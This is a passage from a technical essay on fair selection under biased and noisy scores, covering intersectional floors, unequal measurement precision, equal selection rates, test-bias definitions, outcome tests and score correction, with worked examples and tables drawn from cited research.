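as long as each cell has several places. With 1,000 candidates and a fifth selected, four cells lose about 0.1 per cent and 32 cells about 1.4 per cent. In a pool of 100 with half selected, four cells lose about 1 per cent. If both bias factors are 0.75, two separate floors would do slightly better in that small pool, with a loss of about 0.7 per cent. With factors of 0.25, cell floors would clearly win.

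The number of cells doubles with every group added, so five affected groups produce 32 cells and ten produce 1,024. The pool size sufficient for the proof grows even faster, in proportion to p × 4^p for p groups, so going from two groups to five multiplies it by 160. The formula above suggests far smaller pools are enough in practice, but no formula helps when most cells are empty.

Real categories often have more than two values. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation, which makes 2,520 combinations. An employer with 100 places cannot reserve one for each combination. The paper argues that there is no clear point at which to stop subdividing and no clear moral reason to stop at single groups. *Intersectional Fairness via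 Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) likewise rejects treating every combination as a new group, because the number of combinations grows exponentially and each contains too few people.

An institution also has to know the size of each cell, which can't be worked out from the totals for each group. If half the applicants are women and 30 per cent belong to a minority, minority women could be anywhere from none to 30 per cent of the pool. Mehrotra and colleagues note that the US Census Bureau mostly reports by race or by sex, not by both together. Carvalho and colleagues observe that organizations typically do not compile figures for combined groups either, though the researchers know of no systematic evidence on this. An employer that records each applicant's sex and ethnicity can count the cells from its own files, and it would need the same count to notice that its separate floors had left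 out majority women and minority men.

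## Groups measured with unequal precision

Floors work only if the scores rank people correctly within each group. Real scores contain random error, and institutions often judge some groups more accurately than others. A scoring program, for example, usually has less data on a small group than on a large one. Emelianov, Gast, Gummadi and Loiseau isolated this problem in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* by removing bias from the model. In their model, everyone's score is right on average, and only the size of the random error differs between the groups. They later called this difference *differential variance*.

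### An unbiased ranking that favours one group

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an institution for 100 places. The institution measures half of them precisely and the other half, the noisier group, imprecisely. True value follows the same bell curve in both groups, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 12. Random error has a standard deviation of 5 in the precise group and 16 in the noisier one. Because the error is independent of true value, their variances add, so the scores have standard deviations of 13 and 20.

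The top 100 scores are those above 81. About 14.7 per cent of the noisier group and 5.3 per cent of the precise group score that high, so the noisier group gets 73 of the 100 places, although the groups are equally good and the scores have no bias. Many of its high scorers were lucky. Among people who score exactly 81, true value averages 78 in the precise group and 68 in the noisier one.

The table compares this ranking with three alternatives. The loss is relative to the best 100 people by true value, who average 81.1.

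| Rule | Places, precise group | Places, noisier group | Lowest score admitted, precise | Lowest score admitted, noisier | Average true value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking of raw scores | 27 | 73 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 74.3 | 8.4% |
| Four-fifths rule | 44 | 56 | 77.5 | 84.4 | 75.7 | 6.6% |
| Equal selection rates | 50 | 50 | 76.7 | 85.6 | 76.0 | 6.2% |
| One ranking of expected true values | 73 | 27 | 73.7 | 92.3 | 76.6 | 5.5% |

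If the institution took more than half of the pool, the raw ranking would favour the precise group instead, because the noisier group also has more scores that are low by bad luck. With 900 places, 73 of the 100 people rejected would come from the noisier group. At exactly half, both groups would do equally well.

### Why equal selection rates help

Equal selection rates mean taking the same proportion of each group, which gives both a proportional floor. Here the floor protects the precisely measured group. The four-fifths rule, a weaker rule from US federal guidelines on employee selection, requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the other's.

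*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* proves that selecting both groups at the same rate raises the expected value of the selection, except when half the pool is selected, where it makes no difference. The four-fifths rule and other ratio rules never lower the expected value, but they raise it less than equal rates do. The theorem assumes a large pool, unbiased scores, and the same bell curve of true value in both groups.

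The proof depends on what the last person admitted from each group is worth. For a person with score y, expected true value is

$$\mu+\lambda\,(y-\mu),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\eta^2}{\eta^2+\sigma^2}$$

where μ is the average true value, η its standard deviation and σ the standard deviation of the error. The factor λ is the reliability of the scores, 0.85 for the precise group and 0.36 for the noisier one. Under the raw ranking both groups face the same cutoff, so the last person admitted from the noisier group is worth about 10 points less. Replacing that person with the next one from the precise group raises the total.

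Equal rates narrow the gap but do not close it. The last person admitted is worth 74.2 on average in the precise group and 69.2 in the noisier one, so a few more exchanges would still help. Equal rates therefore move the selection towards the best mix without going past it. Because each exchange gains less than the one before, every exchange up to equal rates adds value, and stopping partway, at four-fifths, also improves the selection.

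Equal selection rates can also make the noisier group look worse after selection. Its recruits average 72.6, against 79.4 for the precise group, even though they faced a higher cutoff. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves that this gap occurs whenever groups differ only in noise and have equal selection rates. A manager who compared the two sets of recruits might wrongly conclude that the institution had lowered its standards for the noisier group.

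### How large the gain is

In the main example of *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, true value has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The noisier group is 40 per cent of the pool, and its errors have a standard deviation of 3, compared with 0.2 for the precise group. By the model's formulas, compared with the raw ranking, selecting the same share of each group raises the average true value of those selected by 44 per cent when the selector takes a tenth of the pool, and by 67 per cent when it takes a hundredth. Under the raw ranking, only about 7 per cent of the top tenth come from the precise group. Selecting more people lets in more of that group's good candidates, which raises the average from 1.57 at a selection rate of 10 per cent to 1.76 at 30 per cent.

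That is an extreme case, because only a tenth of the variance in the noisier group's scores reflects true value. In the milder example with 1,000 applicants, selecting from both groups at equal rates gains 2.4 per cent. These percentages depend on where the scale of true value has its zero, but the gap is also large in standard deviations of true value, at 0.69 in the extreme case with a 10 per cent selection rate and 0.15 in the milder one.

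Simulations with other distributions gave similar results. When true value followed a power law with a tail exponent of 3, equal rates raised value by up to 40 per cent. They sometimes lowered value when the selector took between 30 and 50 per cent of the pool, but never by more than 0.1 per cent. Simulated pools of only 20 people also gave much the same results as very large ones.

The researchers then treated scores from the 2009 entrance exam of the Indian Institutes of Technology as true values and added artificial error, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and between 10 and 100 for women. When the women's error was largest and the selection rate was low, selecting men and women at equal rates gained roughly 20 to 30 per cent. When the errors were similar, equal rates lost about 2 per cent at low selection rates, because more men than women had very high scores and this gap outweighed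 the small difference in error.

### When an interview follows

Many employers use scores only to draw up a shortlist, then interview the people on it. In the 2020 model, the interview reveals true value exactly. Equal shortlisting rates help if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of people hired, or if it includes more than half of the pool. They can hurt at lengths in between.

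When there were final places for 10 per cent of the pool, equal rates increased value by up to 40 per cent if the shortlist was short. In the main example, they reduced value when the shortlist covered about 20 to 50 per cent of the pool. The loss was at most 2 per cent at every noise level tried.

A longer shortlist changes the result because the best people in the more precisely measured group are already near the top of its ranking, so extra interviews there mostly go to people who won't be hired. Good candidates in the noisier group are scattered lower in its ranking, so extra interviews there find more of them. For the same reason, equal shortlisting rates can leave the final selection rates less equal than the raw ranking would.

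### A selector who allows for noise

So far the selector has ranked people by their raw scores. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) adds a selector who knows how noisy each group's scores are and ranks people by expected true value, using the formula above. The formula pulls every score towards the average, and pulls noisier scores further, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. A score of 81 becomes 78 in the precise group but 68 in the noisier one.

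After shrinkage, few people in the noisier group have high scores. The precise group now gets 73 places and the noisier group 27, which is the reverse of the raw ranking, though the reversal is exact only when the groups are equally large. The economist Edmund Phelps used the same mechanism in 1972 to explain racial differences in wages. Under this mechanism, a highly qualified worker earns less if employers can't assess them accurately.

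Equal rates lower this selector's average from 76.6 to 76.0 and raise the raw-score selector's average from 74.3 to 76.0. Shrinkage doesn't change the order within a group, so both selectors choose the same 100 people under equal rates, and whether the rule helps or harms depends only on the average each selector had without it.

Emelianov and colleagues prove a limit on the harm. If the selector takes no more than half of the pool and average true value is not negative, their bound implies that equal rates cost at most

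$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{\nu}\right)$$

of the shrinking selector's value. Here p is the noisier group's share of the pool and ν is the ratio of the two groups' score standard deviations, the noisier group's divided by the other's. In the example the limit is 17.5 per cent and the actual cost 0.8 per cent. However bad the noise gets, the cost can't exceed p. It approaches p when the noisier group's scores contain no information, its average member is worth nothing, and the rule still gives it a share p of the places.

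So a policymaker has to know which kind of selector the rule will apply to. An exam board that is not allowed to consider group membership ranks on raw scores. A lender with a statistical model is closer to the shrinking selector, and so is any program that predicts well-calibrated probabilities, since its predictions stay near the average for people with little data.

*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) gives an example in which 12,000 students apply for 500 places. A program estimates a 90 per cent chance of being qualified for 1,000 of the 10,000 majority applicants and a 1 per cent chance for the other 9,000. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and estimates a 10 per cent chance for each of them. The predictions are accurate for each group as a whole, so about 200 minority applicants are qualified. But if staff review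 applications in order of probability, they fill the class after about 556 reviews, before reaching any minority applicant.

If staff reviewed the two groups in proportion to their size, they would admit only about 11 of those 200. Rastogi and Joachims propose reviewing enough applicants from each group to find the same fraction of its qualified applicants. In this example that would take about 1,300 reviews. The model assumes that reviewers always recognize a qualified applicant, so the class would still consist of 500 qualified students, and the only drawback would be the extra staff time.

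Applicants may also react to how precisely the selector measures them. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) finds that groups with noisier signals get fewer approvals, but that a selector might still prefer to invite applications from them, because their members have less reason to manipulate the signal.

### Better measurement

Most of the loss in the example comes from the noise, and changing each group's share of places can't recover it. Even the best ranking loses 5.5 per cent. If the institution could measure the noisier group as precisely as the other, the loss would fall to 2.0 per cent and both groups would get half the places without any rule. *Signed Exposure* (2026) proves that no transformation of noisy scores, even one that uses group membership, can restore the selection that noiseless scores would give. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information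 and Access* (2020) likewise concludes that affirmative action alone can't solve the problem.

Consumer credit provides good evidence of unequal precision. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) combines credit records for 50 million Americans with mortgage and demographic data. It estimates that the error in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as high for minority mortgage applicants as for others. Training a separate model for each group barely helped. Much of the difference came from minority applicants' credit records, which often cover fewer loans or fewer years.

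In their model of a lender that allows for noise, equally precise scores would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people the lender should have approved anyway. These estimates depend on the model of how lenders decide, but scores were also less accurate for minority applicants in a separate comparison with later defaults.

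### Bias and unequal noise together

An institution that knows little about a group may also undervalue it. Suppose the noisier group's scores are d points too low as well as noisy. Emelianov and colleagues show that the raw ranking over-selects the noisier group only when

$$s<\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

where D is the difference between the two groups' score standard deviations (7 in the example) and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. At a selection rate of 10 per cent, a deduction of 9 points exactly cancels the over-selection. The table extends the example to larger deductions.

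| Points deducted from the noisier group | Its places under the raw ranking | Average true value, raw ranking | Change from equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 74.3 | +1.8 |
| 9 | 50 | 76.0 | 0 |
| 19 | 27 | 76.6 | −0.6 |
| 34 | 6 | 76.0 | 0 |
| Complete exclusion | 0 | 75.5 | +0.5 |

A 19-point deduction from the noisier group's scores happens to have the same effect as shrinkage. An institution that removed this bias but kept ranking raw scores would see its average fall from 76.6 to 74.3. Even excluding the noisier group completely loses less value than ranking unbiased raw scores. Correcting only one of the two errors can therefore make a selection worse. An institution that corrects for both bias and noise gets 76.6 whatever the deduction, so this isn't a reason to keep the bias.

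Equal selection rates hurt for any deduction between 9 and 34 points, a wide range when true value has a standard deviation of 12. They lose at most 0.6 points, compared with a gain of 1.8 when there is no bias. If the bias falls on the precisely measured group instead, it adds to the error from noise, and equal rates help at every selection rate below one half.

Pay can work differently, because employers base it on what they expect of each worker. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) predicts that, under some conditions, a group that employers both underestimate and know less about will earn less on average than an equally skilled group.

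### How limited information can lower scores

Bias and noise may also have a common cause. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (Celis et al., 2023) models evaluation as a process that turns the distribution of true value into a distribution of scores. The process minimizes the expected error, subject to two handicaps that can differ by group.

The first handicap is limited information, as when an evaluator doesn't know a candidate's school or a candidate takes a test in a second language. The model represents this as a minimum amount of randomness in the scores. The second is risk aversion. An evaluator may get more blame for hiring someone weak than for missing someone good, so the model counts overestimates κ times as heavily as underestimates. The resulting density at score x is proportional to

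$$e^{-I(x)/\gamma}$$

where I(x) is the expected penalty for giving that score and γ rises with the required randomness.

If κ = 1 and true value follows a bell curve, limited information only widens the distribution of scores, which gives the noise model of 2020. If κ is above 1, it lowers the average as well. With squared errors and one candidate of known true value, the average score is too low by

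$$\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{\pi}}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\right)$$

A wider distribution would produce more large overestimates, so the process shifts the whole distribution downwards. For a given κ, doubling the distribution's width doubles the average understatement. An evaluator who applies the same caution to everyone can therefore undervalue the group they know less about.

The first section reported how closely a simple model, scaling plus a fixed shift, could turn the advantaged group's distribution into the other group's. Celis and colleagues tested their own model and another simple one, noise plus a fixed shift, in the same way. Lower numbers mean a closer fit.

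| Data | Full model | Only information varies | Only risk aversion varies | Scaling and shift | Noise and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian exam, by birth category | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Indian exam, by sex | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Citations, by sex | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The full model fits citations clearly better than the others, but it has an advantage because the fitted version also includes a shift, giving it three adjustable parameters to the simpler models' two. The fit to men's and women's exam scores shows very little, because the two distributions were already within about 0.08 of each other. Women's scores were also less spread out than men's, and adding noise to the men's distribution can only widen it.

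The exam results don't support the risk-aversion explanation either. The best-fitting κ was 0.0003, which would mean that the process penalized underestimates far more than overestimates, so the separate shift must have lowered the scores. For citations, however, κ was about 23, as the explanation requires.

The model is useful in practice for comparing reserved places with changes to the evaluation. In India, for example, the engineering institutes reserved 3,688 of their 7,440 places in 2009 for students outside the most privileged birth category. The screening test has been available in 11 more languages since 2021, which should reduce the information handicap. Delhi introduced free coaching in 2022, which should reduce the skew in scores.

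In simulations based on the exam, each type of measure did best under some conditions. Which one did best depended on how much the researchers assumed languages or coaching would change the parameters, and they had no measurements of that. The simulations also kept everyone in the correct order within their group. A proportional floor should then come close to the best possible selection in a large pool, so any advantage other measures had over it was presumably small. With real noise, better information would also correct the order within each group, which a floor can't do.

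## Telling a biased score from a real difference

Biased and accurate evaluations can produce identical lists of scores. For example, two pools of 1,000 applicants might each contain two groups of 500, with one group's scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 0.5. In the first pool, the groups are equally good, but the evaluators halve one group's scores. In the second, the scores are accurate, and the lower-scoring group really is worth half as much.

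With 500 places, the ranking takes 333 people from the higher-scoring group and 167 from the other, in both pools. A proportional floor then replaces 83 people from the higher-scoring group with 83 from the other. In both pools, the people removed are worth 5/12 each on average. Their replacements in the first pool are worth 7/12 on average, so the floor recovers the 3.7 per cent that the ranking loses (section 2). In the second pool the replacements are worth only 7/24 on average, so the floor reduces the total by 10.4 from a best possible 291.7, a loss of 3.6 per cent.

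With 100 places, the floor replaces 50 people who average 0.85. Their replacements average 0.95 if the gap is bias and 0.475 if it is real.

| Distribution and selection rate | Gap is bias, no floor | Gap is real, proportional floor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, s = 0.5 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Uniform, s = 0.1 | 5.3% | 20.8% |
| Power law, θ = 2 | 5.1% | 5.1% |

For the power law, let t be the higher-scoring group's cutoff under the floor. If the gap is real, the people selected from that group average 2t and those from the other group average t, for an overall average of 1.5t. The ranking fills the same places with a single cutoff of 0.79t and an average of 1.58t, so the floor loses 5.1 per cent. Ignoring bias and using an unneeded floor lose exactly the same percentage only at θ = 2. At θ = 3, ignoring bias loses 8.3 per cent and an unneeded floor loses 9.1 per cent.

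By these percentages, an institution selecting half its pool, with talent uniformly distributed, should prefer the floor if it thinks bias is about as likely as a real gap. If it selects only a tenth, it should be about 80 per cent sure of bias before choosing the floor. It can't use the scores to judge which is more likely, because every average, spread and selection rate is the same whether the gap is real or due to bias.

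A gap in scores can also be partly bias and partly a real difference. With power-law talent, the same scores could come from a group whose true value is three quarters of the other's and whose scores are reduced by a bias factor of two thirds. The best selection would then give that group 36 per cent of the places. The biased ranking gives it 20 per cent and loses 1.6 per cent of the value, while the floor gives it 50 per cent and loses 1.0 per cent.

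### Two definitions of an unbiased test

Psychologists define an unbiased test in two ways. *Measurement invariance* means that people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. *Prediction invariance* means that people with equal scores later perform equally well on average, whatever their group. Measurement bias is a failure of measurement invariance, but prediction invariance is much easier to check because it requires only scores and later performance records.

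The two definitions conflict when scores are noisy and the groups really differ. Suppose a test has no measurement bias. True value has a standard deviation of 12 in each group and the error has one of 9, so the reliability of the scores, λ, is 0.64. One group averages 65 and the other 55. Among people who score 70, those from the higher group have an average true value of 68.2 and those from the lower group 64.6, because the lower group's scores of 70 include more luck on average. A single prediction for everyone who scores 70 would therefore be too high for the lower group, which psychologists call overprediction.

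Suppose the evaluators now deduct 5.6 points from everyone in the lower group. Someone in that group who scores 70 is then also worth 68.2 on average, so the same score predicts the same value in both groups. The deduction has made the test biased, but the usual check no longer finds a problem. Wicherts and Millsap (2009) make this point in their title, *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias*. Millsap and Meredith (1992) had already concluded in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* that studies using only observed measures cannot in general diagnose measurement bias or rule it out.

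Predicting scores from ratings, instead of ratings from scores, can reverse the conclusion about bias. Suppose supervisors later rate the people who took the original, unbiased test, and the ratings are as noisy as the test. Among people rated 70, the lower group had scored 64.6 on average and the higher group 68.2. An analyst who compares people with the same rating would therefore conclude that the test underestimates the lower group, while comparing people with the same score would suggest that it overestimates them.

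Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, give this reversal as one reason to define test bias by measurement invariance. They also object that prediction depends on which outcome the researcher picks and when it is measured, and that both choices are largely arbitrary. A test might predict first-year grades equally well for two groups but predict graduation better for one of them.

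These are good reasons if the aim is to find out whether equally able people get equal scores. But an institution may only want the most valuable intake. In the example, it would gain 3.6 points by replacing someone from the lower group at the cutoff with someone from the higher group, even though the test is unbiased. Shrinking each score towards its group's average, as in section 6, would capture that gain but treat equally able people differently, so an institution may have to choose between maximizing value and giving them an equal chance.

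### Looking inside the test

Nobody observes ability directly, so researchers infer it from the way a test's parts rise and fall together. The usual model of a person's score x on one item is

$$x=\tau+\ell\,\xi+\text{error}$$

where ξ is the person's ability, the intercept τ is the expected score of someone with ability zero, and the loading ℓ is the number of points the item score rises for each unit of ability. The researcher fits this model to both groups and compares the values of τ and ℓ. If they differ, people of equal ability get different scores on that item.

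A fixed deduction changes the intercept but not the loading. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, warn that many researchers test only whether the loadings are equal, and so can overlook this kind of bias.

The method also needs an anchor, which is an item the researcher is willing to assume is unbiased. If the evaluators took ten points off one group's score on every item, the result would look exactly like a real difference in ability. Splitting the exam in the two opening pools into separate questions would not reveal the bias if the evaluators halved the marks on each one. Zheng (2026) makes the general point in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* that without at least one item that works the same way in both groups, nobody can separate item bias from a real difference in averages.

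Zheng examines four survey questions about child-rearing, on which Black Americans score as more authoritarian than white Americans. Correcting for item bias shrank the difference but did not remove it. The size and even the direction of the item bias varied between surveys, so a correction estimated on one population or wording may not be valid for another.

*High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019), a much larger study, applies both definitions to the SAT, the American college admission test, using data on students who enrolled at 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. It treats the critical reading section as the anchor. At equal estimated ability, Black students' mathematics scores averaged 0.35 standard deviations lower than white students', and Hispanic students' averaged 0.19 lower. For the writing section, both differences were 0.02.

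If that were the only error, Black students should have earned higher college grades than their scores predicted. But their first-year grades averaged 0.17 points lower than those of white students with the same estimated ability and high-school grades. An ordinary regression on observed scores gave a gap of 0.19 points, so test noise explained little of the average gap.

The mathematics result depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the reading section does not understate Black students' ability. If it does, the real bias in mathematics is larger than 0.35. The second is that one general ability lies behind all three sections, so a real difference in mathematical preparation would look like bias in the mathematics section. Treating that difference as bias might be right for a college that cares only about general ability, but it would be wrong for an engineering department.

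### From biased items to wrong selections

An institution that finds a biased item still doesn't know how many people it has wrongly rejected. In 2004, Roger Millsap and Oi-man Kwok proposed a way to work this out. Lai, Kwok and colleagues (2017) turned their method into a computer program in *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy*.

The analyst begins with each group's estimated intercepts, loadings, error variances and distribution of ability. If ability and the errors are normally distributed, these determine how total score and ability vary together in each group. The analyst then sets one cutoff for the score and another for ability, which together classify everyone as rightly selected, wrongly selected, rightly rejected or wrongly rejected. Finally, the analyst repeats the calculation with the biased items' parameters set equal across the groups,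 usually at a weighted average, and compares the results.

Lai and colleagues illustrate this with a depression questionnaire from an earlier study of 4,903 older people in China and 1,903 in the Netherlands. They use four questions about positive feelings, scored so that a high total means few such feelings. On the question about feeling "good", Dutch respondents score 0.86 points lower than Chinese respondents at the same underlying level. The questionnaire selects about 14 per cent of the combined population as people who may need help.

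| | Chinese, equal items | Chinese, actual items | Dutch, equal items | Dutch, actual items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share selected | 15.2% | 17.3% | 8.1% | 4.9% |
| Share of those in need who are selected | 65.6% | 68.8% | 60.9% | 45.6% |
| Share of those selected who are in need | 67.3% | 64.6% | 53.5% | 69.5% |

One of the four items causes the questionnaire to miss more than half of the Dutch people who need help. Lai and colleagues present this as a demonstration rather than an evaluation of the questionnaire, and they assume a population with five Chinese people for every two Dutch people.

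Their figures also imply, though they don't discuss it, that about 65 per cent of the people selected across both groups are in need, with or without the item bias. Because the Dutch have less need on average, a selector using noisy scores and trying to maximise correct selections would mark them down somewhat anyway. The bias moves mistakes from one group to the other without making the selection as a whole less accurate, so an institution that checked only its overall success rate would not detect it.

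Item biases can also cancel out. In one invented example, three of four items are biased, some for the lower-scoring group and some against it, yet the share of that group selected falls only from 18.9 to 18.4 per cent. Strong statistical evidence that items are biased is therefore not enough to justify changing who gets in. Calculating the effect on selection isn't hard, but researchers rarely do it. Lai and colleagues found 79 articles that cited Millsap and Kwok and tested real data for measurement invariance, and only one of them had done this calculation.

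Unequal error rates can also occur without bias. In another example from Borsboom and colleagues, no items are biased, but the groups' average abilities differ by half a standard deviation. Among the people selected, 71 per cent of those from the higher-ability group belong in the true top quarter, compared with 58 per cent from the lower-ability group. Borsboom and colleagues prove that an unbiased test generally produces differences like this when groups differ in average ability.

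### The later performance of those admitted

An institution that keeps records of how its recruits perform can use the *outcome test*, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in 1957. If recruits from one group do better than the rest, the institution has probably held that group to a higher standard. Arbuzov cites a study of start-up investment as an example. Among the companies a given male investor showed interest in, those led by women later outperformed those led by men.

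The outcome test distinguishes the two pools at the start of this section. The next table adds a third pool with the same scores, in which the lower-scoring group has 80 per cent of the other group's true value and the bias factor is 0.625. Half of each pool gets in.

| Cause of the gap | Lower-scoring group, value at the cutoff | Lower-scoring group, average of those selected | Higher-scoring group, value at the cutoff | Higher-scoring group, average of those selected |
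|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Some of each | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Real gap only | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Comparing averages gives the right answer in the first row and the wrong one in the other two. When the gap is entirely real, both groups face the same standard, but the higher-scoring group's recruits do much better because more of them are far above the cutoff. Someone comparing averages would wrongly conclude that the institution discriminates against that group. In the mixed pool, the averages are equal even though the evaluators mark one group down by more than a third.

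Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, illustrate it with a lender that approves everyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to repay. One group of borrowers repays 71 per cent of the time and another 64 per cent, only because the groups' risks differ. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that average success rates could also mislead in real data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

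Power-law talent is an exception. If there is no noise, the averages differ by exactly the same factor as the cutoffs, whether or not there is also a real gap (by the first property in section 2). But such averages vary so much by chance that only an employer with many recruits could rely on this.

For other distributions, the comparison has to concern people at the cutoff. Arbuzov derives what it would find there if scores are noisy, both groups' true values follow bell curves with the same spread, and bias is a fixed deduction. Write d for the total number of points by which the bias separates two equally good candidates. (Arbuzov adds half of this to one group's score and subtracts half from the other's.) The difference in true value at the cutoff, affected group minus other group, is then

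$$\lambda d+(1-\lambda)\,(\mu_{\text{affected}}-\mu_{\text{other}})$$

where μ is a group's average true value. The first term is the effect of bias that section 2 described. The second is the effect of a real gap, and it pulls the other way if the affected group's average is lower. In the test with a reliability of 0.64 and a real gap of 10 points, a deduction of 5.6 makes the terms cancel. That is the same deduction that concealed the bias from the prediction check, because comparing people at the cutoff is a prediction check at one particular score.

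A difference in true value between groups at the cutoff does not establish bias, because unequal precision can also produce it. In section 6, for example, unequal precision meant that people who scored 81 were worth 78 in one group and 68 in the other. Whatever the cause, replacing people at the cutoff from the lower-value group with people from the higher-value group would raise the total, so an institution that cares only about value can act on the difference without deciding whether the scores are biased.

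Candidates right at a cutoff are hard to find, because there are few of them and most selectors don't record exactly where the cutoff was. Gaebler and Goel describe one solution, which is to use cases assigned more or less at random to stricter or more lenient decision-makers, but few institutions assign cases that way. Simoiu and colleagues propose estimating the cutoffs and the groups' distributions together. Gaebler and Goel object that the result depends on the assumed shape of those distributions, which can't be determined from the data alone.

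They propose a simpler test, which is to infer a higher standard for a group only if it has both a lower selection rate and better results among those selected. They prove that this inference is right if the share of candidates who belong to the group rises or falls steadily with the expected outcome. In the table above, the test correctly finds a higher standard in the first pool and none in the last. It would miss the higher standard in the mixed pool, where the averages are equal, so a positive result is much more informative than a negative one.

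The proof can fail if one group's expected outcomes are more spread out, for example because the lender can more easily tell good risks from bad in that group. In Gaebler and Goel's counterexample, a lender applies the same 50 per cent standard to everyone. It approves 50 per cent of one group, of whom 62 per cent repay, and 38 per cent of the other, of whom 67 per cent repay. The combined test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group. Gaebler and Goel found that their condition held approximately in data on lending, law students, bail and police stops. However, they could only estimate the risks in those data, and they add that a lender may know less about one group because it has chosen to ignore useful information.

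### Estimating the bias from past hires

An employer might hope to avoid performance records altogether and work backwards from the people it has hired. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to do this in their power-law model. An employer makes one hire a year for m years from large pools that contain r affected candidates for every other candidate, and N of the hires come from the affected group. The bias factor that makes this record most likely is

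$$\hat\beta=\left(\frac{N}{(m-N)\,r}\right)^{1/\theta}$$

The estimate is 1 when the affected group's share of hires equals its share of the pool. If the two groups are the same size, θ = 2, and 10 of the 50 hires come from the affected group, the estimate is 0.5.

That figure is uncertain even if the model is correct. With so few hires, chance alone would allow a range from about 0.36 to 0.70. The tail exponent θ matters as much, since the same record gives 0.31 if θ is 1.2 and 0.63 if θ is 3.

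The more serious problem is that the formula assumes all applicants come from the same distribution of true value. Kleinberg and Raghavan state this assumption openly, but because of it the estimate can't tell an employer what they would most like to know, which is whether the scores are biased or the groups really differ. If the affected group's true values were half as high and the scores were accurate, the group would still get 20 per cent of the jobs and the formula would still return 0.5. An employer can infer only the bias factor multiplied by the ratio of the groups' true values from the hiring record.

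Performance records could show how much of the gap is bias. In the same model, the affected group's hires are worth on average 1/β times as much as the other hires. If the two groups of hires perform equally well, β is 1 and the real ratio is 0.5. If the affected group's hires are worth a third more, β is 0.75 and the real ratio is 0.67. This works only if there is no noise, talent follows a power law and performance is measured fairly.

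### When the performance measure is biased

Managers who hire people often rate their performance too, and they can make the same mistake both times. In the first pool, the groups are equally good, but the selector halves one group's scores. The people selected from that group are worth 0.83 on average, compared with 0.67 for the others. If the managers who rate them also halve that group's ratings, the average ratings will be 0.42 and 0.67. These are also the averages in the pool where the gap is real, so the two pools now have identical outcome records as well.

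When scores are noisy, an even smaller bias in recruits' ratings can hide the bias in selection. If the groups are equal, the scores have a reliability of 0.64 and one group loses 10 points at selection, that group's recruits at the cutoff are worth 6.4 points more than the other group's. Deducting 6.4 points from their ratings would hide this difference completely, and deducting more would make the hiring process appear to favour them.

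Because the error has a direction, some results are more useful than others. If the ratings are probably biased against the affected group and its recruits are still rated higher than the others, the case that the institution passes over good people is stronger than the ratings alone indicate. If its recruits are rated the same or lower, the institution has learned very little. For instance, the lower grades of Black students in the SAT study could reflect a real difference in preparation, worse conditions at college or biased grading, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

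Researchers can measure this effect directly when they add the errors themselves. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) does so for software that outlines objects in pictures. The researchers corrupted the reference outlines for one group of images, then compared the software's accuracy on the two groups. In photographs of faces, raising corruption from 50 to 75 per cent increased the true difference in accuracy from 5.5 to 17.0 per cent. The difference measured against the corrupted outlines fell from 11.4 to 10.0 per cent, so the software seemed to become fairer. The paper calls this a "biased ruler effect".

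A selection program trained on biased ratings has the same problem. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that a model that predicts such ratings perfectly will reproduce their bias to the extent that it can infer a candidate's group from the application. High accuracy on past ratings therefore does not show that a model is unbiased.

Repeated scoring of cases whose right answer is already known reveals a bias that judges share. Comparing the judges with one another doesn't reveal it. Arbuzov points out that a shared bias cancels when an auditor compares two judges' scores, and that a bias shared by two panels makes the panels agree more.

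Hiring seldom offers such cases, but an experimenter can approximate them by giving evaluators the same application and changing only the applicant's apparent group. Any average difference in scores is then measurement bias, and the experimenter needs no performance record to establish it. However, the experiment detects only bias that the evaluators add. If an exam result in the application is ten points too low, both versions contain the same error, and evaluators who score them identically pass it on.

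## Correcting scores instead of reserving places: the US employment test

An employer that knows how far its evaluators mark a group down can correct that group's scores. If affected candidates score three quarters of their true value, dividing their scores by 0.75 restores the right order, and the employer can take the top candidates without reserving any places. If it doesn't know the size of the bias, it can reserve a minimum number of places for the group, or rank candidates within their own group and compare the ranks. State job offices in the United States ranked applicants within racial groups in the 1980s, and Congress banned the practice in 1991.

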